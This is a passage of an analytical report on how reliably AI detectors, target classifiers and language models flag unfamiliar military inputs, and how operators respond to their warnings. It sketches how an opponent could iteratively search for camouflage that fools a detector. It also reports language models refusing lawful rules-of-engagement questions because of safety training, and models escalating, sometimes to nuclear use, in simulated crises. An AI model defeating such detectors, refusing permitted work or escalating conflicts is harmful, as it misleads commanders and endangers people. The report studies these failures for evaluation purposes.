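Benchmarks test detectors on unfamiliar images that nobody designed to deceive them, but an opponent can pick whichever disguise works best. The average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will catch a deliberate disguise, such as the Marines' cardboard box.

The weaknesses above suggest several ways to do this. Kim and Yoon cite earlier work in which generative detectors became even more likely to rate images as familiar when the images were reduced to a single constant colour. A plain cover or a smoke screen might have a similar effect, although the experiments altered digital images, not real objects. Against a feature-based detector, an opponent could reproduce only the features that the network relies on. A launcher hidden under a canvas cover and a truck's frame may have nearly the same features as a truck. The detector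 would then accept it, and the classifier would confidently label it "truck".

An opponent who obtains a copy of the software can search systematically for a disguise. Nalisnick and colleagues note that many studies have found it easy to find or create inputs on which a network is confident and wrong. The search changes an image slightly, checks whether the score has improved, and repeats. An opponent with access to the detector's score can easily include it in the search. Turning the altered image into paint or netting that works from many angles is much harder, and keeping the detector secret makes the search harder still. But secrecy does not help against simple disguises that an opponent can test by watching which vehicles get attacked.

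Garov and Chaudhuri's condition for successful detection was that familiar and unfamiliar inputs be at least a minimum distance apart. Camouflage and decoys are attempts to reduce that distance.

### Gross mismatches and larger models

Detectors are much more useful for large mismatches, such as the photographs and noise that the detector in the radar study always flagged. A detector like this could easily catch real faults such as a broken sensor, a file in the wrong format or a video feed connected to the wrong program.

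A detector may miss even a gross mismatch that any person would notice. Confidence scores, for example, could not separate a striped texture from an animal. A developer therefore has to test each kind of gross mismatch with the actual network and detector.

Larger pretrained models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. On a difficult set of new classes, Li and colleagues found that detection based on the model's confidence missed 77% of unfamiliar images with a fairly small network and 56% with a very large one pretrained on images from the internet. The oracle's error also fell, but slowly, and was still above 5% for the largest model. Detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar classes, but that data is unlikely to include a secret weapon.

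A stronger model can also assign higher confidence to the mistakes it still makes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on 50 others. They focused on unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, because many systems send only low-confidence cases to a person. A confidence threshold accepted 48% of these aircraft as known types when the classifier used an older network, and 87% when it used DINOv2, a much stronger pretrained model.

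The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger of stronger models. The older network correctly identified and accepted only 10% of the known aircraft, compared with 50% for DINOv2, so nobody would have fielded it. The two networks were also highly confident about different groups of unknown aircraft, and the percentages don't show how large those groups were. Still, the result shows that better features don't make a high confidence score safe to act on.

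Chen and colleagues propose checking whether there is enough evidence for the predicted class before accepting an image. Their method tests whether the image is close to training examples of that class, whether it is clearly closer to them than to other classes, and whether its features fit the familiar data as a whole. On the aircraft, this cut acceptance of high-confidence unknowns to 7%. But it also rejected 70% of the known aircraft, which an analyst would then have to check by hand. The simple confidence threshold rejected 48%. The method still beat the alternatives when all of them rejected the same share of known aircraft, so being stricter doesn't fully explain the gain.

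### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

A commander needs to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and unfamiliarity matters only as a clue to that. An object of a new class is always misclassified because none of the available labels is correct. But when a familiar object looks different, unfamiliarity can be no guide to error, as happened with network D on the clean simulated images. For these cases, Li and colleagues recommend making the classifier accurate despite the change instead of training it to raise an alarm.

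This suggests building a system that estimates the chance of error directly. It could combine confidence, distance from the training examples and information about the sensor or the weather, and learn from the classifier's past answers which combinations tended to be wrong. It would then flag a familiar-looking image of a kind the classifier often gets wrong, without flagging an unusual image that the classifier handles well.

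Predicting the classifier's errors is a better goal than detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't necessarily easier. An error predictor has to learn from examples of the classifier's mistakes, which come from conditions where someone already has the correct labels. Its estimates can fail under distribution shift, as confidence scores do. It would also have no examples of mistakes on a weapon that nobody has seen, so a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs would still be useful.

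The change of target is easier to apply to testing. A test can report the share of wrong answers that pass without a flag and the share of right answers that the detector flags. AUROC on a set of foreign images doesn't show how many wrong answers will reach a user. For network A on real radar images from a similar angle, the two shares were 53% and 23%. For network D on clean simulated images, they were 6% and 90%. From these figures, a buyer would know that the first detector misses most errors and that the second flags so many correct answers that its warnings mean little.

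## Do language models say when a military question is beyond them?

A language model can answer "I don't know" to any question, unlike the target classifier that had no label for a harvester. Whether it does so at the right time depends on how its developers trained it. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of general knowledge, not military work.

### What counts as unfamiliar?

A language model's training distribution is much harder to describe than that of an image classifier, whose training images engineers can look through. During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and developers of the leading models disclose little about what the collection contains. Even a full list of the documents would not show how well they cover a given subject, because a radar might appear in one accurate manual or in a thousand copies of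 the same mistaken article.

Developers then use *post-training* to change how the model responds, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore answer the same question differently. When the model is used, the software may also add documents, search results or earlier messages to its input. A model can't have learned about last night's drone attack in training, but it may answer questions about the attack well if it is given the right report. It may also make mistakes about a common tank if the report it is given is out of date.

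A language model's fluency doesn't show whether a military question is beyond it. Grammar and military phrasing are common throughout the training text, so a model can use them to state a fact it has learned thoroughly or one it has just made up. Even specialists can struggle to tell whether a model made a mistake because the question was unfamiliar. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list prompts unlike the training data as one source of error, and they considered this as an explanation for why the model DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". But a related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly, so they thought the mistake probably had more to do with the weaker model than with the unusual question.

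Suppose a staff officer asks a language model for a flight route past a new air-defence radar. The model may lack the radar's range, which is *missing knowledge*, and it could report that. If it gives a made-up range of 150 km, that is an *invented fact*. It might also have the correct range from a document and still route the aircraft over a ridge where the radar can detect them, which is *poor judgement*. A better document can supply missing knowledge, and abstaining avoids invented facts, but neither does much to prevent a bad plan built from correct facts.

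### Why models guess

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement, and Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. For pretraining, they begin with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Take a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives them a high or low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

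$$err \ge 2\,err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $err$ is how often the model generates errors, $err_{iiv}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining. With birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones will sort about half of them wrongly, and the formula then implies that nearly every date it generates is wrong.

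Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many military details are probably facts of this kind, such as the name of a battalion's commander or the frequency of a rare radar variant.

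A program can avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could make a language model behave more like this, but developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. On those nine, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

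Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to lose one point by answering. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for general benchmarks to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the use. An army buying a tool for one task has an easier job. It could set a low threshold for suggesting ideas and a very high one for reporting the location of a hospital.

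Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer does not always stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Ways to detect a guess

Anyone who asked three times would have noticed that something was off. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turns this check into a number. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and groups together the replies that mean the same thing. If $p_j$ is the share of replies in group $j$, the entropy is

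$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Suppose an analyst's tool queries a language model ten times about which brigade holds a bridge. Five replies name the 4th Brigade, three name the 6th and two name the 9th. The entropy of the replies is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten named the 4th, however they phrased it, and 2.3 if each named a different brigade. The replies are grouped by meaning because "the 4th holds it" and "it is under 4th Brigade control" give the same answer in different words.

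The method takes more time and computing because it needs several replies to each question. It also detects only guesses that vary from one reply to the next. A model may repeat the same false claim every time if it learned the claim from many copies of one article or was given an out-of-date report. As with ensembles of image classifiers, agreement is weak evidence when all the answers share a source of error.

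A cheaper method is to ask the model whether it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, compute the score from the probabilities that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

Other developers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal values whether its answer will be right. Both methods can become less reliable after the model is trained further. Fu and colleagues trained seven open models on new facts and used AUROC to measure how well $J$ separated the questions each model got right from those it got wrong. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of $J$ fell in six. In the worst case, a model's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

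That result matters to armed forces that train a commercial model on their own documents, because the model may learn the documents but become worse at predicting whether its answers will be right. Fu and colleagues could repair most of this damage by retraining the model to make those predictions. In the worst case above, this retraining restored the AUROC to 0.79 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the questions were general trivia, so the size of the effect in a large military model is unknown.

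Letting a model reason first does not necessarily make its judgement more reliable. When one of the models worked through mathematics problems, its $J$ moved towards 0 or 1 as it wrote more, which shows that it became more certain. But this part of the study compared $J$ with the model's final "yes" or "no", not with whether it solved the problem, so it does not show that the judgement became more accurate.

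Developers can also train a model directly to decline questions it can't answer. Fu and colleagues reward a model for judging correctly whether it can answer, then for either a correct answer or a sensible explanation of what it lacks. They penalise it for declining questions it could have answered, since otherwise it could avoid every mistake by never answering. Such training can reduce accuracy on other questions. In their tests, an earlier method for teaching a model to report its confidence raised AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.69 to 0.81 on new trivia questions. But accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 81% to 50%.

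### How often current models guess

The most widely used public measure comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A revised version, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy.

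Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it did not get right. The firm published the following rates in autumn 2026.

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
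| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's November post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index", and the others come from its late October post "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1". The effort setting also seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at only 4% on medium effort.

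The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right, though it is easily misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. If one model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and guesses wrong on half of the other 200, then 100 of its 900 answers are wrong, or 11%. If another gets 400 right and guesses wrong on 11% of the other 600, then 66 of its 466 answers are wrong, or 14%. The first model guesses far more often on questions it can't answer correctly, but the answers it gives are slightly more reliable overall.

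In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, out of the 21% it did not get right, which implies a hallucination rate above half. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A small model can achieve that by declining most questions, which would be safe but not very useful to an intelligence staff.

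For military purposes, the large spread between models is more informative than any single figure, because it shows that strong language models need not guess often, and a buyer can ask for one that abstains. But the questions test factual recall in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A low rate of guessing is some evidence that a model will abstain rather than guess a missile's range, but hardly any that it will recognise a flawed plan. Search tools only partly make up for missing knowledge because, as Artificial Analysis points out, a model needs knowledge to choose what to search for. A model that misreads a military abbreviation may look up the wrong thing and then answer confidently from what it finds.

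### Tests on military rules and manuals

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the closest military equivalent, tested models on 519 three-option questions about the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. Three language models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them. The 20 models with published scores got between 81.1% (Mistral 7B) and 95.4% (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0). Most were small or are now outdated, so current leading models would probably do better.

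These scores don't measure whether a model recognises its limits. The questions had no "I don't know" option, and any reply other than A, B or C counted as a refusal and therefore a failure. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for teaching models to guess. A model picking at random would get about a third of the questions right.

In most refusals, the model declined to discuss the subject rather than admitting that it didn't know the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B, for example, declined some questions on when a unit may fire, apparently because words like "engage" triggered their safety training. A commander would need to know whether a model refused a lawful question for this reason or because it lacked the knowledge to answer. Refusals were rare, at 1.7% for the model that refused most.

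Some of the questions may also have been easier than they look. One sample question is about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. One wrong option bans any attack that kills civilians, and the other allows such attacks without restriction. The right option is the only moderate one, so a careful reader could pick it without knowing the law. The questions also did not take models far from their training data, since the rules are public documents that pretraining may well have included. Johns and colleagues found that models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values or judging proportionality, and that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action. They recommend a separate checker that flags uncertainty and passes the case to a person, and they caution that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

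*Retrieval-augmented generation* can supply knowledge that a model lacks. Software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for the Brazilian Air Force, to run on a laptop without an internet connection. It splits manuals into short overlapping passages, finds the 20 that best match a question, ranks them again with a second model and gives the language model no more than five.

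Dantas and colleagues gave the system and four image analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions about a manual on identifying electronic equipment. The analysts, who could consult the manual, took 26.5 minutes on average. Three of them got all ten right and the fourth got eight. The system also got eight right, which equals only the lowest analyst's score, although the paper says it "matches the human score". It took 7.1 minutes when it returned just a letter for each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it added a written justification, which the researchers consider essential for checking its work.

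Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison, and the 14-billion-parameter model was small. Still, the system made two mistakes on a subject for which it had the manual. Either it retrieved the wrong passages or the model misread the right ones, and a user who received only an answer letter would have had no warning of either.

### The US Air Force planning exercises

The fullest evidence on planning comes from a US Air Force series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. DASH-2, held in July 2025, was the exercise described earlier in which AI tools produced ten plans in seconds. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write software that matched weapons and aircraft to targets. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that not all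 of the AI plans would have worked and that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

This is poor judgement rather than an invented fact. The plan fails because the tool did not connect the weapon, the target and the clouds. All three could be real, so checking each fact against a database would find nothing wrong.

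Other officials were more positive. The US Department of War described the software as about as accurate as people, and DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes Col. John Ohlund, the project's director, saying much the same. He said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90%. This is compatible with the earlier, less positive account, because staff under time pressure also make plans that don't work.

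Speed makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 1,800 of each company's solutions would be invalid. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a commander most needs to know how often the top few are valid, but officials did not publish that figure.

The next exercise, DASH-3, in autumn 2025, had much better results. According to Henley's official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from staff, who took about 19 minutes. The organisers observed no hallucinations.

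Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the 97% figure applies only to the best of several tools. The staff were mostly trained in air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the company behind the winning tool had reformatted all of them so its software could read them. Ohlund said no tool was ready for operational use.

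The scenario was new to both the software and the staff, so DASH-3 is evidence that AI tools can cope with an unfamiliar problem when people give them complete, tidy data. It is weaker evidence about war, where reports are late, contradictory or missing. It also left the weakness from DASH-2 largely untested, because the simulation could not fully include weather and organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Henley also quotes Ohlund's warning that language models may not have learned military jargon and acronyms.

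In May 2026, the Air Force linked three types of tool. One identified objects and events, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last produced plans. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. One officer said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. But DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) gives no figure for how many plans were viable, and analysts were still working on the data when it was published. Henley's official account of a later exercise, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no such figure either.

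None of these accounts identifies which tools used language models, so the results don't transfer directly to chatbots. Nor does any report how often a tool declined a problem or warned that a plan was doubtful. This second gap matters more, because a tool whose plans are 97% viable is far more useful if it can identify the other 3%.

### Simulated crises

Ohlund said that future exercises would pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Researchers have already put language models in such situations by having them play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each run simulations with eight imaginary countries. All five models, which are now very old, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

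Kenneth Payne of King's College London tried the same idea with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned in some detail about what their opponents believed and intended. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw. The literature on nuclear strategy is large and public, so a lack of knowledge does not explain this result.

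It is harder to say whether these choices were mistakes, because a real crisis happens once and nobody can rerun it to see whether backing down would have been better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) instead compared models with 214 national security specialists in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the specialists broadly agreed, but they differed considerably in the individual actions they chose. These differences do not prove that the models were wrong, because the specialists had not lived through such a war.

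This also limits the methods for detecting guesses. Measuring semantic entropy could reveal that a model recommends a blockade in half of its replies and negotiations in the other half, which would be a useful warning. If the model recommended a blockade every time, the entropy would be zero, which would show only that the model was consistent. Training a model to abstain requires examples of right and wrong answers, which don't exist for a crisis unlike any before it.

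## How do operators respond to missing, false and frequent warnings?

Detectors miss unfamiliar inputs and language models often guess, so the person reading the output is usually the last who can catch an error. That person can make two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

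Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two errors that come from automation bias. In an *error of commission*, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a harvester labelled "tank". In an *error of omission*, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. Their example of algorithm aversion is the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress.

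### Identifying aircraft with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

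People changed their answers about 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, and those who got none right did so over 25% of the time. Harder rounds raised the rate by about three percentage points, but people had less time in these rounds and the aircraft was also better hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

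These rates measure how much the advice influenced people, not automation bias, because changing a wrong answer is an improvement. The average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so many participants had good reason to listen to anyone who seemed to know more.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time, while civilians did so 9.0% of the time. The totals behind these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill and AI background, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Military training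 may explain the gap, but the study can't show that it does, and cadets are not yet serving officers.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because the study seems to have counted people as rejecting correct advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. The civilian analysis covers 1,592 rounds, roughly the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice would have matched the person's first answer.

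*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* also found evidence of aversion to AI advice. In the study, 57 computer science students judged recommendations about cyber threats and disagreed more often when they thought an AI had produced them. Students with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendations.

Senior decision-makers may also be wary. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran on AI in nuclear command systems. Players advising a leader during a crisis between four fictional countries expressed more confidence in human sources than in machines. Some said that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt human intelligence reports but have no such sense for algorithms. Others replied that people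 probably overestimate the accuracy of human reports.

The exercise didn't measure the size of this gap, and the players included AI researchers, whose questions shaped the discussion. Wehsener and colleagues think a group of decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. What people say about a machine in a discussion may also differ from what they do when its output contradicts their judgment.

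### When the advice is wrong

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a machine contradicts them. Participants saw eight images in a row, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

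When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. People in a second experiment also deferred to the robot in most cases. But participants were less sure of the answers they reversed than of those they kept. They also had only a faint memory of the image to weigh against the robot's opinion, whereas a drone analyst can usually look at the image again.

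Radiologists who had the image in front of them did not do much better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
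|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment resembles distribution shift more closely than the others do. The radiologists came to trust the system because it was right, and then it started making mistakes without looking any different. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The review cautions that the numbers don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

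A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators using a target classifier that works very well on familiar images may therefore be less prepared for its errors on unfamiliar ones.

A study with a co-author from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory seems more encouraging. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance from a supposed AI or from people, and half of the guidance was wrong. Participants agreed with correct guidance 76% of the time and wrong guidance 43% of the time. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying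 on it more when it was useful.

The numbers don't support that conclusion. In an earlier study, people without guidance classified 67% of faces correctly. Participants who ignored the guidance would therefore have agreed with it about 67% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The guidance raised agreement by about nine points when it was right and ten when it was wrong, so it influenced people about equally in both cases. The influence was modest, and participants classified 57% of faces correctly when the guidance was wrong. Whether the guidance came from an AI or from people made no clear difference.

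Tiredness can make people worse at judging their own answers. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible underwater threats. When participants were alert, the software did not improve detection. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, although their detection rate with the software didn't fall.

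Language models may add another problem, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Language models can mislead experts, though. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a leading model's wrong answers biased physicians' diagnoses.

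### People and models on unfamiliar cases

None of these experiments compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, were among the first to do so. They trained simple models on three tasks and recruited 1,296 people for each. One task was to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release, and another was to predict whether they would reoffend. The models for these two tasks learned only from defendants older than about 25, so younger ones were unfamiliar. The third task was to guess a person's profession from a biography, and short biographies were the unfamiliar cases.

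| Task | People alone, familiar | Model alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but people never did significantly better than the model alone. People were less likely to accept the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones in the two court tasks, but not with the biographies.

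The court tasks were a hard test of human review because people were also less accurate on the younger defendants. Analysts may be able to correct military software much more often. For example, an overhead view of a missile may confuse software trained on oblique views but be easy for an analyst to recognize. Liu, Lai and Tan's models were also much simpler than current ones.

### Does showing uncertainty help?

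If users knew which answers were doubtful, they could check only those. Liu, Lai and Tan cite earlier studies in which confidence scores helped people decide when to agree with a model. More elaborate displays don't necessarily help. In Liu, Lai and Tan's own experiment, some participants could change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. People tended to find this useful, but it didn't make them more accurate.

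The aircraft experiments tested a simpler signal. In some rounds the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in others as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was labelled as tested and 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate under both labels, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets took more notice of the label, but this didn't show that labels improve decisions, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong.

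Operators may also misread a probability. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion article by a military pilot and a data engineer, describes a hypothetical soldier whose tablet rates a group of men as 59% likely to be hostile. One soldier might treat that as a coin toss and another as near certainty, although it means 41 such groups in 100 would not be hostile. The article predicts that users who don't understand probabilities will either let the software decide or stop trusting it after an apparent mistake. It recommends training in statistics and a specialist in each unit who can explain the software.

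Operator training can't correct inaccurate confidence scores. With the Air Force program that was 25% accurate when it reported 90% confidence, an operator who had learned to respond sensibly to confidence scores would have made more mistakes than one who ignored them. Displaying uncertainty helps with unfamiliar inputs only if the score changes when the input does, and calibration often fails on such inputs.

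### How many alarms can people check?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives a separate warning when an input is unfamiliar, but such inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 detections a day, of which 100 (1%) are unfamiliar. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. The operator sees 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, and gets no warning about the remaining 10 unfamiliar cases.

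Only 15% of these alarms are real, so an operator who dismissed every one without looking would be right 85% of the time and would soon have plenty of experience to justify it. People in the experiments above received advice rather than streams of alarms, so the results don't show how quickly the habit of dismissing alarms would form.

A 90% catch rate is also optimistic for unfamiliar objects that resemble the training data. In the benchmark results described earlier, the best detector missed 60% of such images at the same false-alarm rate. At that miss rate, the operator would see 535 alarms, of which 40 were real, and 60 unfamiliar cases would go unflagged.

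Moving the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same detector.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar cases caught | Familiar cases flagged | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Unfamiliar cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 159 | 38% | 40 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 10 |
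| Low | 98% | 15% | 1,583 | 6% | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 30 more unfamiliar cases but produces 426 more alarms, or about 14 checks for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low requires about 125 checks for each extra case. The right choice depends on how much harm a missed case could do. Making 125 checks may be reasonable before a strike near a hospital but excessive for a routine count of trucks.

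The best threshold also depends on how many alarms staff can check. If they have time for 200 a day and pick them at random, they will find about 31 unfamiliar cases at the middle threshold. The high threshold produces only 159 alarms, so they can check them all and find 60. A more sensitive detector can therefore leave more errors uncorrected. Checking the most unfamiliar cases first avoids this, as long as nobody treats the unchecked alarms as cleared.

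The right threshold can change suddenly. If a war starts in a new region and 30% of detections are unfamiliar, the same detector would produce 3,050 alarms a day, 89% of them real. Operators who had learned in peacetime that most alarms were false would now be wrong to dismiss them, and would have five times as many to check. The detector would also miss 300 unfamiliar cases a day, even if it still caught 90% of them.

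The absence of an alarm also affects people. In the original example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged detections are unfamiliar, so a missing flag is good evidence that an input is familiar but much weaker evidence that the answer is right. If the classifier is 95% accurate on familiar inputs, about 470 of the unflagged answers are wrong. An operator who assumes that unflagged answers are right may stop checking them, which is an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

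### What can a human reviewer catch?

The case for human review is that people and software tend to fail on different inputs. A harvester in a field or a Marine under a cardboard box would probably not fool an analyst. The cadets' results also suggest that people with some training can resist wrong advice when they can check it themselves. In the easier rounds, the cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features and could see enough of the plane to use the guide.

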